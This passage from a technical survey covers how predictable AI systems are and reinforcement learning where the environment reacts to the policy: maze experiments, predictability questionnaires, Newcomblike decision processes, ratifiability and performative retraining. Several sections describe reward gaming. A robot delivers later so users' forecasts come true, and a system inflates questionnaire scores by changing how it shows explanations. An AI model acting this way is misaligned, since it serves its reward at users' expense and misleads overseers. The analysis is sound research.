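The measured errors for the separate mazes add up to 32.1, 17.2 and 10.3, slightly more than the printed totals, and the steps add up to slightly less than their printed totals. These differences don't change the comparison.

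The model's predictions were close for the random policy but much too pessimistic for the consistent one. Lepers and colleagues attribute this error to people quickly learning the robot's order of preference. In a large room, a robot that prefers right to down goes straight to the far wall and then follows it, so people can tell from one or two moves what it will do in the rest of the room.

People may also have expected straight lines from the start. The order of preference could change from one maze to the next, so participants could not carry it over. With the predictable policy, they tended to make mistakes where the robot turned. Lepers and colleagues suggest including the robot's direction in the state, so that turning takes a separate action and the shortest plans favour straight lines.

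The predictable policy's lead over the consistent one comes from a single maze, the sixth. Its shortest path is 84 steps, far longer than in any other maze, and its many small rooms make a fixed order of preference less useful. People made 10.1 wrong guesses there with the consistent policy and 2.3 with the predictable one. Over the other six mazes together, the consistent policy did slightly better, with 7.1 wrong guesses compared with 8.0 for the predictable policy.

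Nineteen people are enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the sixth maze, particularly because each of them saw all three policies. They are too few to establish whether differences of half an error in the simpler mazes are real, and Lepers and colleagues relied on standard errors instead of formal significance tests. Testing more people on the same mazes would do little to show how often real buildings resemble the sixth one, so a follow-up would need more mazes as well as more people.

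The heat maps of errors show another gap in the model, in which the user starts afresh at every step. After an unexpected move, people were slower and more often wrong over the next few steps, even where only one move made sense. Some said afterwards that they had planned their guesses several steps ahead and couldn't correct them in time. One surprise can therefore cause several wrong guesses.

### A policy that stands still

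The designer could ask the user to guess the system's next state instead of its next action. This makes no difference in most of the mazes, but Lepers and colleagues give a two-state example in which the best policy never finishes the task.

We can picture the example as a robot at a gate that sticks. If the robot waits, it stays where it is. If it pushes, it gets through to the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put. The user knows that the robot should push, but a push will probably fail, so she predicts that the robot will still be at the gate.

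A robot that waits forever never proves her wrong and scores 0. For a robot that keeps pushing, the value of the start state satisfies

V = 0.9 × V + 0.1 × (−1),

so V = −1. The robot loses 1 because its success is the only thing she fails to predict.

This problem disappears when the user guesses actions. She expects the robot to push, so her guess is wrong whenever it waits and right whenever it pushes. Lepers and colleagues prove that rewarding predictable actions always leads the system to finish if the user's own MDP is a well-defined problem of reaching a goal. A system that never finishes must keep returning to some state from which her best policy would move on, so the expected number of wrong guesses grows without limit.

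Another remedy is to give the robot a penalty c for each step. Without discounting, any positive c is enough, because the penalty for waiting forever grows without limit, while pushing takes 10 steps on average, for an average total penalty of 1 + 10c.

With a discount factor, a very small penalty may not be enough to make the robot push. If γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is c / (1 − 0.9) = 10c for waiting forever and (c + 0.1) / 0.19 for pushing. At c = 0.05 these are 0.5 and 0.79, so the robot still waits. It pushes only if c is more than 1/9, because discounting limits the total penalty for never finishing.

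### Trade-offs and incentives

A system may do its task worse in order to be easier to predict, even when it finishes. In the first maze, the predictable policy took 17 steps instead of 15, but people made 1.1 wrong guesses, the same as with the consistent policy. In the sixth maze, the predictable policy took two extra steps, and people made almost eight fewer wrong guesses. Lepers and colleagues solved a firefighting problem on a computer, without human observers. In that problem, the system sometimes went to a more distant water source because the route was less ambiguous.

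With a step cost, the designer has to decide how much a correct guess is worth. The alley saves the robot one wrong guess but adds two steps, so it is worth taking only if the penalty for a wrong guess is greater than the penalty for two steps. Alternatively, the designer can minimise wrong guesses subject to a limit on the loss in task performance. This is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve.

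The right value for a correct guess depends on what the user does with it. For example, suppose the robot can deliver the resident's parcel in the morning on 70% of days, and nobody can tell in advance which days these will be. A morning delivery is worth 10 and an afternoon delivery 8, with a bonus b if she forecast the time correctly. Once she knows the robot's habits, the two obvious policies have these expected utilities:

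- Come in the morning whenever possible: 9.4 + 0.7b, because she expects mornings and is right 70% of the time.
- Always come in the afternoon: 8 + b, because she is always right.

The second is better if b is more than about 4.7. If a correct forecast is worth only 2 to her but the company sets the bonus at 6, the robot stops coming in the morning. She learns to expect less from it, so her forecasts are all correct, but her true utility falls from 10.8 to 10.

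In Lepers and colleagues' MDP, the system cannot do this, because the user's guess in each state is fixed and the system can only choose which states to visit. The incentive appears when a company trains the system on the guesses of real people, who learn from what they see. A penalty for each step doesn't remove this incentive, since coming every afternoon may take no more steps than coming in the morning.

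It also helps to reward only the forecasts that people use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predictability should take priority over performance, but that people often need to predict success or safety rather than every action. In its example, six self-driving systems perform equally well on average. One does worse as roads get more winding, so a passenger can tell when to rely on it, while another fails in no obvious pattern. Similarly, the resident needs to know when the parcel will come, and a robot that takes unexpected streets to arrive on time does her no harm. Arrival time is therefore a better target for prediction than the robot's next step for most customers, though not for a pedestrian standing in front of it. Putting predictability ahead of performance is harder to accept as a general rule, because the afternoon robot is perfectly predictable and can still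 leave the resident worse off.

### Feeling able to predict

Collecting guesses takes effort, so a company may prefer to ask users whether its system seems predictable. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire for this, with six statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." They compared its scores with how well people could predict a simple program that labels sentences as positive or negative in mood.

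Each of 200 people saw 20 examples of the program's output, predicted its output for new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. Some saw explanations of which words had mattered, shown as coloured text or bar charts. Others saw no explanations. For two groups of 25, the program added random noise to its scores for words.

| Change | Effect on the feeling of predictability | Effect on correct predictions |
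|---|---|---|
| Coloured text instead of bar charts | Higher | No clear effect |
| Random noise in the program | No clear effect | Lower |

Across all participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was only 0.05. But in a statistical model that also included trust and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program predicted it moderately better, while those who trusted it more predicted it worse.

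Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of a sentence's mood and didn't notice how little they knew about the program. In an earlier test with coloured shapes and meaningless labels, where people had no such intuitions, the scores varied with how predictable the program was. The groups that saw noise in the sentence experiment were small, so it could have missed a modest drop in the feeling. People may also judge a moving robot differently from a program that works with sentences.

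In the maze experiment, people's impressions mostly agreed with the measurements. They rated how easy the robot was to anticipate on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.75 for the random policy, 4.85 for the consistent one and 5.35 for the predictable one. But they rated the consistent robot as slightly more logical than the predictable one, probably because the consistent robot always took a shortest path.

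If the company rewards a system for high questionnaire scores, the system can raise them by changing how it displays its explanations, without becoming easier to predict. It is safer to base the reward on correct guesses about what the system will do. The questionnaire is still useful as a separate check, because a robot can be easy to predict but annoying to work with. Some people found this with the robot that planned for two observed moves.

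### Predicting behaviour in new situations

All of these measurements come from situations like the ones in which people watched the system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what even a perfect observer with unlimited data could infer about a system's decisions in other situations. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where it is observed. The observer sees what the system does there and what follows, but not the model.

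In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among patients whose blood pressure is naturally at a certain level, B always works and A works half the time. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. These patients may differ in other ways from those who reach the level naturally, so B's success in the first group doesn't guarantee that the AI will choose it for the second.

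Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match everything the observer has seen and disagree about the new patients.

| Internal model | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

Behaviour narrows the possibilities a little, but more data of the same kind would not reveal which model the AI has. Before seeing any data, the observer knows only that the AI's expected success rate for B minus that for A lies between −1 and 1. The data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, which still includes zero, so she cannot rule out either treatment.

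Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. For changes that fix a variable at a known value, as the second drug does, they derive an exact test for weak predictability that uses only observed behaviour. The observer is more likely to be able to rule out a decision if the fixed value was already common in the familiar environment. If the system knows that something has changed but not how, she can never rule out any decision.

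These limits apply to someone who has only watched the system. The delivery company can inspect the robot's program and map, so it may be able to predict much more than the resident can. The resident also may not need a full forecast. If the only dangerous decision is to cross a flooded bridge, she only needs to rule that one out.

So she can't tell from a high predictability score on ordinary days what the robot will do when the council closes a street. Bellot and colleagues show that observations from several environments give tighter bounds than observations from one, provided the system's internal model is accurate in each of them. When the company tests how well people can predict the robot, it should therefore include days with closed streets, heavy snow and failed traffic lights.

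## Forecasts that follow the policy, and what ordinary learning does

A resident who has read the robot's program can work out what it would do on a day unlike any she has seen, and her forecast changes as soon as the program does. Someone who has only watched the robot may be wrong about such a day.

### When a forecast follows the policy

People can also learn a policy without reading any code. The company may publish how the robot behaves, for example by promising that it always stops for pedestrians. It may also run the same program on thousands of robots. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that successful software normally has many copies. A driver who has never met a particular automated car may still know how it drives, because she has read about the model or met others like it. Drivers could learn in this way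 to cut in on the careful cars that Bell and colleagues describe.

Long experience with the robot can have nearly the same effect. If the resident moves her forecast halfway towards each new delivery, all deliveries before the last five together have a weight of only about 3%. If the company changes the robot's program once a year and the robot always drives the same way between changes, her forecast matches the current program for almost the whole year. An MDP with q in the state is still the exact model, but a learner that leaves q out and ignores later deliveries faces much the same problem as if she had read the program.

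### Newcomblike decision processes

In a Newcomblike decision process, transitions and rewards depend on the policy. They must also be defined for actions the policy never takes, so that one can ask what a robot that everybody expects to be careful would earn from a single fast run. At the gate, which has the same expected payoffs as Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the robot would earn 15 from that run.

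Most of their results are for continuous processes, in which a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the transitions and rewards. They think continuity is realistic even when somebody has the agent's source code. Extracting exact probabilities from the code can be infeasible, but anyone who has it can run it many times and count how often it takes each action, and these frequencies change smoothly with the policy.

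One could also model many of these situations as games. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and another responds to it, as drivers respond to the company that makes the cars. Game theory assumes that the second player chooses the response that is best for her, whereas in a Newcomblike decision process she can respond in any way. Bell and colleagues consider the decision process more suitable for traffic, because most people probably don't reason rationally about unlikely disasters such as crashes, and they rely on a simplified idea of how the car behaves. The drawback is that the decision process yields recommendations only for the robot, while a game can yield them for everyone involved.

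### Where a learner can settle

Let q_π(s, a) be the true expected return from taking action a in state s when the environment responds to π and the robot follows π afterwards. A policy is stable if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest q_π. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable, and Bell and colleagues call it strongly ratifiable.

Their main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a stable policy, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. The theorem requires that the learner eventually choose only actions with the highest estimated values, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges.

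To prove this, suppose the policy converges to π, but some action is worse than the best one by δ under q_π. Once the learner's estimates are accurate enough, its estimate for that action is also at least δ/2 below its estimate for the best one. The learner therefore takes the action less and less often, so π must give it probability 0.

Q-learning and SARSA meet the condition on accuracy in any continuous process if they try every action infinitely often and their learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. SARSA also has to become greedy. When the policy has almost stopped changing, so have the rewards and transitions, and the process is very close to an ordinary MDP. The usual contraction argument then works, with an extra error that goes to zero.

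Every continuous process has at least one stable policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used in a standard proof that games have equilibria. They match each policy π with all the policies that would be best if the environment stayed as π made it. By the theorem, at least one policy is among its own matches.

We can see the result directly when there is one state and two actions. Let D(p) be the first action's reward minus the second's when the policy takes the first with probability p. If D(1) is at least 0, always taking the first action is stable. If D(0) is at most 0, always taking the second is stable. Otherwise D is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it crosses 0 at some p between them. Both actions are equally good at that p, so the policy that mixes them with that probability is stable.

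A stable policy can be much worse than the best one. At the gate, fast driving earns 5 more than careful driving for every p, so the only stable policy is to always drive fast, which earns 5 instead of 10. There can also be several stable policies. In a coordination game, two copies of the same program each choose between a and b. They earn 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both stable, because a program that switched alone would earn nothing. A learner that settles on b therefore earns half as much as one that settles on a. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is also stable, since both actions then earn 2/3.

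In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the best policy randomises and no value-based learner can settle on it. We can picture a robot that chooses between two streets, where residents object more strongly the further the program departs from an even split. If p is the probability of the first street, the rewards are

first street: 1 − 100(p − ½)²

second street: −100(p − ½)².

The expected reward is p − 100(p − ½)², which reaches its maximum of 0.5025 at p = 101/200. But for every p, taking the first street earns 1 more than taking the second. A learner therefore moves towards always taking the first street, which is the only stable policy and earns −24.

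Exploring less would not help in this example. If a learner stops trying some actions, its estimates for them can stay wrong forever, and Bell and colleagues show that it can then converge only to a weakly ratifiable policy, meaning one where all the actions it takes are equally good under q_π. The policy with p = 101/200 is not even weakly ratifiable, because it takes both streets and one is better by 1. The only other policy the learner could converge to is always taking the second street, which earns −25.

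At the gate, however, a robot that stops exploring can do well by luck. Every policy that doesn't randomise is weakly ratifiable there, including always driving carefully. If the robot finds the gate open on its first few careful runs and closed on its first few fast ones, it estimates the value of driving carefully at 10 and of driving fast at 5. If it then stops experimenting, it always drives carefully and earns 10 each time.

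### Death in Damascus

A puzzle by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper shows why a policy may have to randomise. A traveller in Damascus can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city she will be in tomorrow and has already decided to go to the predicted city. She survives only if the prediction is wrong.

In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows her policy and goes to each city with the same probability as she does. Survival is worth 10 and dying 0. If she goes to Aleppo with probability p, she survives with probability 2p(1 − p), so her expected utility is 20p(1 − p). This is 0 if she always goes to the same city and 5 if she tosses a fair coin. The coin toss is also stable, because each city is then worth 5.

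In the asymmetric version, dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Damascus is then worth 10p and Aleppo 10 − 5p.

| Probability of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo | Expected utility of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 8.33 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The two cities are equally good only at p = 2/3, so this is the only stable policy. It is also the best policy, because expected utility, 20p − 15p², is highest there. A learner that converges to it therefore does as well as possible, but not every learner can converge.

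Softmax choice can produce a 2-to-1 mixture because it turns a small difference in estimates into a difference in probabilities. Bell and colleagues simulated softmax learners whose temperature after n steps was n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. They counted a run as successful if the learner rated Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps, which separates the mixed policy from always going to Aleppo. They did 20,000 runs for each of most values of α, and 510,000 for each value between 0.5 and 0.55. The learners reliably found the mixed policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

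The success rate had a kink at α = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues believe is real. Random errors in the learner's estimates may explain it. With α = 0.3, the temperature after 5,000 steps is about 0.08, and a 2-to-1 mixture requires the estimate for Aleppo to be about 0.05 higher than the one for Damascus. The random error in an average of n rewards shrinks like n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than this, the errors become large compared with the gap the learner has to maintain, and it ends up strongly favouring one city.

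### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy learner always gives most of the probability to a single action. If it keeps exploring while ε shrinks to 0, it cannot converge in either version of Death in Damascus, because the only stable policy is a mixture it can never produce. It goes to one city until the results are bad enough, then switches to the other.

The share of the learner's visits to each city might still converge. Bell and colleagues show that, in problems with one state, any actions that keep a positive share in the long run must be equally good when the learner always takes them. As exploration fades, the learner takes an action almost only during periods when it is the favourite, so the action's estimated value approaches its value under a policy that always takes it. The learner would then abandon any action with a lower value than the others.

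In the asymmetric version, always going to Damascus is worth 0 and always going to Aleppo is worth 5, so only one city can keep a positive share of the visits. It can't be Damascus, because Aleppo would look better whether the traveller went there rarely or often. If the shares converge, the traveller therefore goes to Aleppo almost every time and gets an average of 5 instead of 6.67.

Lowering the temperature slowly doesn't always make softmax learners converge either. The Repellor Problem has three actions, and its only stable policy is to take each a third of the time. Near that policy, the most probable action also earns the most, so small imbalances tend to grow. Bell and colleagues, who built the problem, prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges on it if its temperature falls to 0, it explores forever, and it uses the same learning rate for all actions.

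A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the learner, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Wins and losses are equally likely, so a policy's average score is −9 times its chance of winning. The best policy is to play the same move every time, which always draws. This policy isn't stable, because against an opponent who always plays rock, paper would score 1. The only stable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which scores −3 on average.

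Learners seem to chase the better move from rock to paper to scissors and back. Bell and colleagues show five runs of a softmax learner whose policy doesn't settle, and five runs of an ε-greedy learner whose cycles keep getting longer. The cycles probably lengthen because the learner's estimates average over its whole past, so each new result changes them less as the past grows. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that slowly cooling softmax learners never converge here and that even the action shares of ε-greedy learners never converge. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, some value-based learners do learn the even mixture, which is the best policy in that game.

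The theorem about stable policies applies to neural networks if their estimates converge to the true values, which is often not guaranteed. The results about action shares apply only to problems with one state, and all the simulated problems have one state. Bell and colleagues note that learning was slow given how simple these problems were, and they left policy gradient and model-based methods for later work.

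### Whether a rational policy has to be stable

The theorem describes which policies learners can settle on, whether or not those policies are good. Some philosophers also consider stability a requirement of rationality, a view known as ratificationism. They distinguish a decision from the act that carries it out, and hold that a decision is rational only if the act has the highest expected utility given that one has made the decision. For the robot, the policy is the decision and the action is the act.

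This view has some appeal in the gate example. A robot that has decided to drive carefully can expect to find the gate open, and it would then gain 5 by driving fast, so its decision gives it a reason to abandon that decision. A policy of always driving fast doesn't have this problem.

The obvious objection to the stable policy is that a robot following it earns half as much as the careful robot. A defender can reply that the careful robot does better because the resident opened the gate for it, and that once the gate is open, driving carefully only loses time. The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge the action with the forecast held fixed or the policy together with the forecast it produces.

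Ratificationism has a further difficulty if the decision-maker cannot randomise. A traveller who decides on Damascus should then expect Death there and wish she had chosen Aleppo, and the reverse is true if she decides on Aleppo, so neither decision is stable. Cooper and colleagues use a ratificationist version of causal decision theory, and they allow randomisation partly because the theory works badly without it.

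The dispute matters less to somebody designing a robot. As Oesterheld notes, philosophers have argued that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend replacing themselves with slightly different theories, so even someone who accepts one of them may not want to build it into a robot. But timing still matters to a causal theorist, who can approve of committing to one box before the predictor makes its forecast because the commitment then affects the forecast. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor based its forecast on her DNA at birth, causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes, however early in life she commits.

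### Policy gradients and language models

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so one might expect them to notice that careful driving opens the gate. The standard estimator doesn't. Suppose the robot drives carefully with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and the gate is open with the same probability, whichever action the robot happens to draw. The estimator multiplies the return by the score, which is 1 − p for careful driving and −p for fast driving. The gate's contribution averages out to zero because it is independent of the action. Only the 5 for driving fast remains, and the average estimate is

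−5p(1 − p).

The robot's expected utility is 5 + 5p, and its true gradient is +5p(1 − p). The estimate has the right size but the wrong sign, so the method steadily trains the robot to drive fast. More data or a better baseline would make the estimate less noisy but wouldn't correct its sign.

The result can differ if the resident predicts the action itself. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that what a policy gradient learner does in such problems depends on which rewards it credits to an action. Suppose the resident is right 90% of the time and the robot receives its 10 for an open gate before it decides how to drive. If it credits each action only with later rewards, careful driving gets 0 and fast driving gets 5, so it learns to drive fast. If it credits each action with all the rewards in the run, careful driving averages 9 and fast driving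 averages 6, so it learns to drive carefully. In an ordinary MDP, the two methods give the same gradient on average. They also agree, but are both wrong, when the forecast depends only on the robot's probabilities, as in the calculation above.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues tested deep and policy gradient learners in an environment that simulates the learner. On a quarter of turns there is a button, and the learner earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the environment checks whether the learner would push a button if there were one, and the learner loses 1 if it would and earns 1 if it wouldn't. Always pushing therefore averages −0.5 a turn and never pushing averages +0.5, although pushing is better whenever there is a button.

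| Learner | Average reward per turn over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
| DQN | −0.47 |
| A2C, an actor-critic method | −0.50 |
| PPO | −0.24 |

All four learned mainly to push, which is consistent with the theorem about stable policies, though the theorem doesn't formally cover A2C or PPO. A learner that pushes with probability p averages 0.5 − p, so PPO's score corresponds to pushing about 74% of the time. PPO may have been slower to learn to push, and five runs of each learner in one environment can't show that it is better at such problems in general.

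Another common practice is to collect data under the current policy, find the best policy for those data, install it and repeat. At the gate, one round replaces careful driving with fast driving. In Death in Damascus, each round sends the traveller to the other city. Mandal and colleagues proved that a smoothed version of repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment is not too sensitive to changes in the policy.

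Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies the case without that restriction. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the traveller's policy makes more likely, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. No single policy is then stable, because Death switches cities as soon as the traveller's probability of choosing Damascus falls below one half.

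But suppose she picks one of two policies at random each time, tossing either a fair coin or a coin very slightly biased towards Aleppo. Death goes to Damascus when she uses the fair coin and to Aleppo when she uses the biased one, so Death goes to each city half the time. Always choosing the same city would then do no noticeably better on average than tossing the coins, so the mixture is almost stable.

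Mandal proves that a simple learner can always find a mixture that is stable in a weaker, local sense, however abruptly the environment responds. In each state, the learner gives more weight to actions that have done well so far. Local stability weights each mistake by how often the current policy visits the state where it occurs. A robot that almost never reaches the end of a long alley therefore counts as losing almost nothing by choosing badly there, even if another policy would reach it every day. A single policy is locally stable exactly when no small change to it would improve the return while the environment stays fixed. Full, global stability can be impossible even for mixtures, but only if the policy affects transitions. If the policy affects only rewards, as at the gate, Mandal's guarantee covers global stability too.

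None of these works trained a language model. When the prompts and the scoring program stay fixed during training, no forecast responds to the policy, so the problem doesn't arise. It can arise when a company retrains a released model on the reactions of users who have learned its habits, because every user deals with a copy of the same model.

What such a system learns can also depend on what the person scoring it sees, as Oesterheld shows for a single decision. In the earlier example, the resident predicts the robot's action and is right 90% of the time. If the company measures the time saved on each run and uses that as the reward, the robot's own way of learning or reasoning determines what it does. If the company sees only how the robot drove, it has to estimate the time saved. It could use the average saving for each driving style, which is 9 for careful and 6 for fast. Or it could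 reason that driving style cannot affect a gate that is already open or closed, and always score fast driving 5 higher. A robot that maximises its score will drive carefully under the first rule and fast under the second. Similarly, when people rate a language model's answers without seeing the results, their way of estimating those results becomes part of what the model learns.

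## Choosing a policy when the forecast responds to it

At the gate, the stable policy is always driving fast, which is worth 5, and the optimal policy is always driving carefully, which is worth 10. Before choosing an algorithm, a designer has to decide whether to look for a stable policy or the optimal one.

Sometimes one policy is both optimal and stable. If the resident's forecast of when her parcel will arrive matches the policy, always coming in the morning is optimal and earns 10. It is also stable, because an afternoon delivery when she expects a morning one would earn only 8 − 6 = 2. Always coming in the afternoon is also stable and earns 8, as is coming in the morning a third of the time, which earns 6. The designer therefore only has to find the best stable policy. In the gate example, no stable policy earns more than 5, so the robot can earn 10 only by keeping to a policy that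 it always has a reason to abandon.

### Commitments the resident can rely on

Suppose the robot makes a new plan at every corner. It sets out intending to drive carefully, finds the gate open and plans again. Careful driving is now worth 10 and fast driving 15, so it drives fast. A resident who has read the program knows that it replans, so she forecasts fast driving and keeps the gate closed, and the robot gets 5. She will forecast careful driving only if something binds the robot to it. Several things could do this:

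- A program that chooses its policy once and never replans in the yard, along with a way for her to check that the robot is running it.
- A speed limiter that switches on in the yard, so that fast driving is no longer a possible action.
- A payment to her whenever the robot drives fast through the yard. If the payment is more than 5, careful driving is better for every forecast, so it becomes stable and the company never has to pay.
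- Future deliveries, if she judges the robot by its record and they matter enough to make careful driving worthwhile.

Payments and future deliveries change what the robot gains by driving fast, so they still work if the company retrains it. A fixed program lasts only until the next retraining, because a learner that tries driving fast with the gate open finds that this earns 5 more.

The resident also has to know about the commitment, since a hidden speed limiter leaves her forecast and the gate unchanged. Commitments make the robot less flexible. For example, a robot with a hard speed limit can't hurry out of the way of an ambulance. The company can allow exceptions, but only ones the resident can check. Otherwise she will expect the robot to claim one whenever it is late.

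If nothing can bind the robot to a policy, the optimal policy is unattainable, and the designer should look for the best stable policy or change the payoffs.

### Stability in economics

Economists developed similar ideas to study emotions and expectations. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs depend on what people believe as well as what they do. An ordinary game can describe the gate, where the resident's forecast matters only because she acts on it, but not a parcel that is worth less because it surprised her. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given everybody's beliefs, and the beliefs are correct. Geanakoplos and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if payoffs change continuously with beliefs. The three stable policies for the parcel are equilibria of this kind.

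In 2006, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin applied the idea to a person whose own expectations affect how she feels about an outcome. A personal equilibrium is a plan she would carry out given the expectations the plan creates. Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at 100 and the price is 120. Her utility is the ordinary value of the shoes and money, plus each gain and minus twice each loss relative to what she expected.

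| | She buys | She leaves without them |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to buy | 100 − 120 = −20 | 120 − 200 = −80 |
| She expected not to buy | −20 + 100 − 240 = −160 | 0 |

Both plans are personal equilibria, because whichever one she expects to follow, she does best by following it. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she picks the better plan, which here is not to buy. In a 2007 paper, they also considered choices that a person commits to long enough before the outcome for her expectations to adjust. She then compares each plan under the expectations it creates, which amounts to looking for the optimal policy. In their theory, as at the gate, the right standard depends on whether she commits before the expectations form.

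Correct beliefs don't guarantee a good outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that influence what they predict, describes the same problem for a system that only makes forecasts. Such a system can usually find a forecast that makes itself true, but its score can still be arbitrarily bad.

### Repeated retraining

Mandal and colleagues introduced performative reinforcement learning, a framework for studying environments that respond to the policy a learner deploys. They use a smoothed version of repeated retraining to look for a stable policy. In each round, the learner treats the latest rewards and transition probabilities as fixed and chooses the occupancy measure d that maximises the expected return minus (λ/2) × Σ d(s, a)².

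The subtracted term is a regulariser. It penalises a policy for concentrating on a few actions, which makes the policy change gradually as the rewards change. In Death in Damascus, it can stop the traveller from switching cities every round. If she last went to Aleppo with probability p, her next probability is

½ − (10/λ) × (p − ½),

or the nearest possible probability if this is below 0 or above 1. With λ = 20, her distance from a fair coin halves each time, so she goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525. With λ = 5 the distance doubles until she is switching between certainty of one city and certainty of the other. She settles down only if λ is more than 10, which is how much the value of each city changes as p goes from 0 to 1.

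The general theorem has the same form. Mandal and colleagues assume that the response is smooth, meaning that rewards change by at most εᵣ times the change in the occupancy measure and transition probabilities by at most εₚ times that change. Retraining then converges to a stable policy for the regularised problem if

λ > 12 × S^1.5 × (2εᵣ + 5S × εₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states. The remaining error shrinks by a constant factor or more each round. But the condition is very demanding. With two states, γ = 0.9, εᵣ = 0.01 and no effect on transitions, λ has to be about 6,800. If rewards are at most 1, a penalty this large swamps them and the policy mostly just spreads its visits evenly.

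Smaller penalties were enough for retraining to converge in the simulations. One agent steered a shared vehicle across a grid, and others could override it after seeing its policy, but lost some reward by doing so. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the others reacted very sharply to small differences in value. When they reacted more gently, it converged if λ was large enough, and converged faster as λ increased.

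A regulariser also changes where the policy settles. In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, λ = 20 moves the probability of Aleppo from 2/3 to about 0.55, which lowers utility from 6.67 to 6.45. In the gate example, retraining with λ = 10 immediately settles on driving carefully a quarter of the time, which gives a utility of 6.25, compared with 5 under the stable policy. Utility is higher only because the penalty happens to favour some careful driving.

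Mandal and colleagues also show that the policy found by retraining is close to optimal if the environment responds weakly enough. In their two-action example, where a small number ε sets the strength of the response, the optimal policy yields only ε/8 more than the stable one. The response at the gate is much stronger, so looking for a stable policy there loses half of the possible utility.

### Gradual and abrupt responses

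People often need time to adjust to a new policy. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. They assume that the environment settles down if the learner keeps the same policy. The learner can retrain after every round or keep the same policy for several rounds before retraining. With their new method, the learner also keeps the policy for several rounds, but trains on data from several of them instead of only the last. This method needs fewer samples per round when the environment changes slowly, and it converged significantly faster than the other two in their simulations.

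All three methods search for stable policies. If the resident at the gate learns from past deliveries, these methods lead to fast driving, even when an MDP with her forecast in the state would lead to careful driving. The company should therefore use that MDP whenever it can estimate her forecast, and use retraining only when it cannot tell what people have learned.

For abrupt responses, Mandal also limits how far a mixture of policies can be from global stability, without any assumption about how rewards respond. If no policy moves the transition probabilities for any action more than ε from some fixed reference, a simple learner finds a mixture in which switching to one fixed policy would gain at most

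√(ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)² + γε / (1 − γ)³,

where A is the number of actions and T the number of deployments. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and returns of at most 10, it takes about 3,500 deployments to bring the first part down to 1. With ε = 0.001, the second part is 0.9 however long the learner continues. The guarantee also requires the environment to respond to the policy drawn from the mixture each time. It therefore doesn't cover a resident who knows only the mixture.

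### Adding the response to the gradient

If something binds the robot, the designer can look for the optimal policy. The ordinary policy gradient pushes the robot towards fast driving because its derivation assumes that θ doesn't affect rewards or transitions. Without this assumption, the same derivation gives

∇J = E[G(h) × Σ ∇log π(a given s)] + E[G(h) × Σ ∇log T(s, a, s′)] + E[Σ γᵗ × ∇R(s, a)],

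where each sum is over the steps t of a run. The ordinary gradient comes first, followed by the policy's effect on transitions and its effect on rewards.

We can treat the gate's opening as a transition with probability p. The score ∇log T is then 1 − p if the gate opens and −p if it stays closed. An open gate is worth 10 more than a closed one, so this part of the gradient averages 10p(1 − p). Adding the ordinary gradient of −5p(1 − p) gives 5p(1 − p), so the robot now learns to drive carefully.

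In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derive a gradient with these three parts and build an algorithm on it. In one of their examples, a bank's lending policy changes the credit scores of later applicants, so the best approval threshold for today's applicants differs from the best one after the scores have shifted. In their simulations, the algorithm achieved significantly higher returns than two methods that look for stable policies.

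The algorithm's theoretical guarantee is weak. For one common family of policies and environments, the algorithm gets within ε + 1/(1 − γ) of the optimal return. With γ = 0.9, the second term is 10, which is the maximum possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1. So the evidence for the method comes mainly from the simulations.

### Estimating the response from nearby policies

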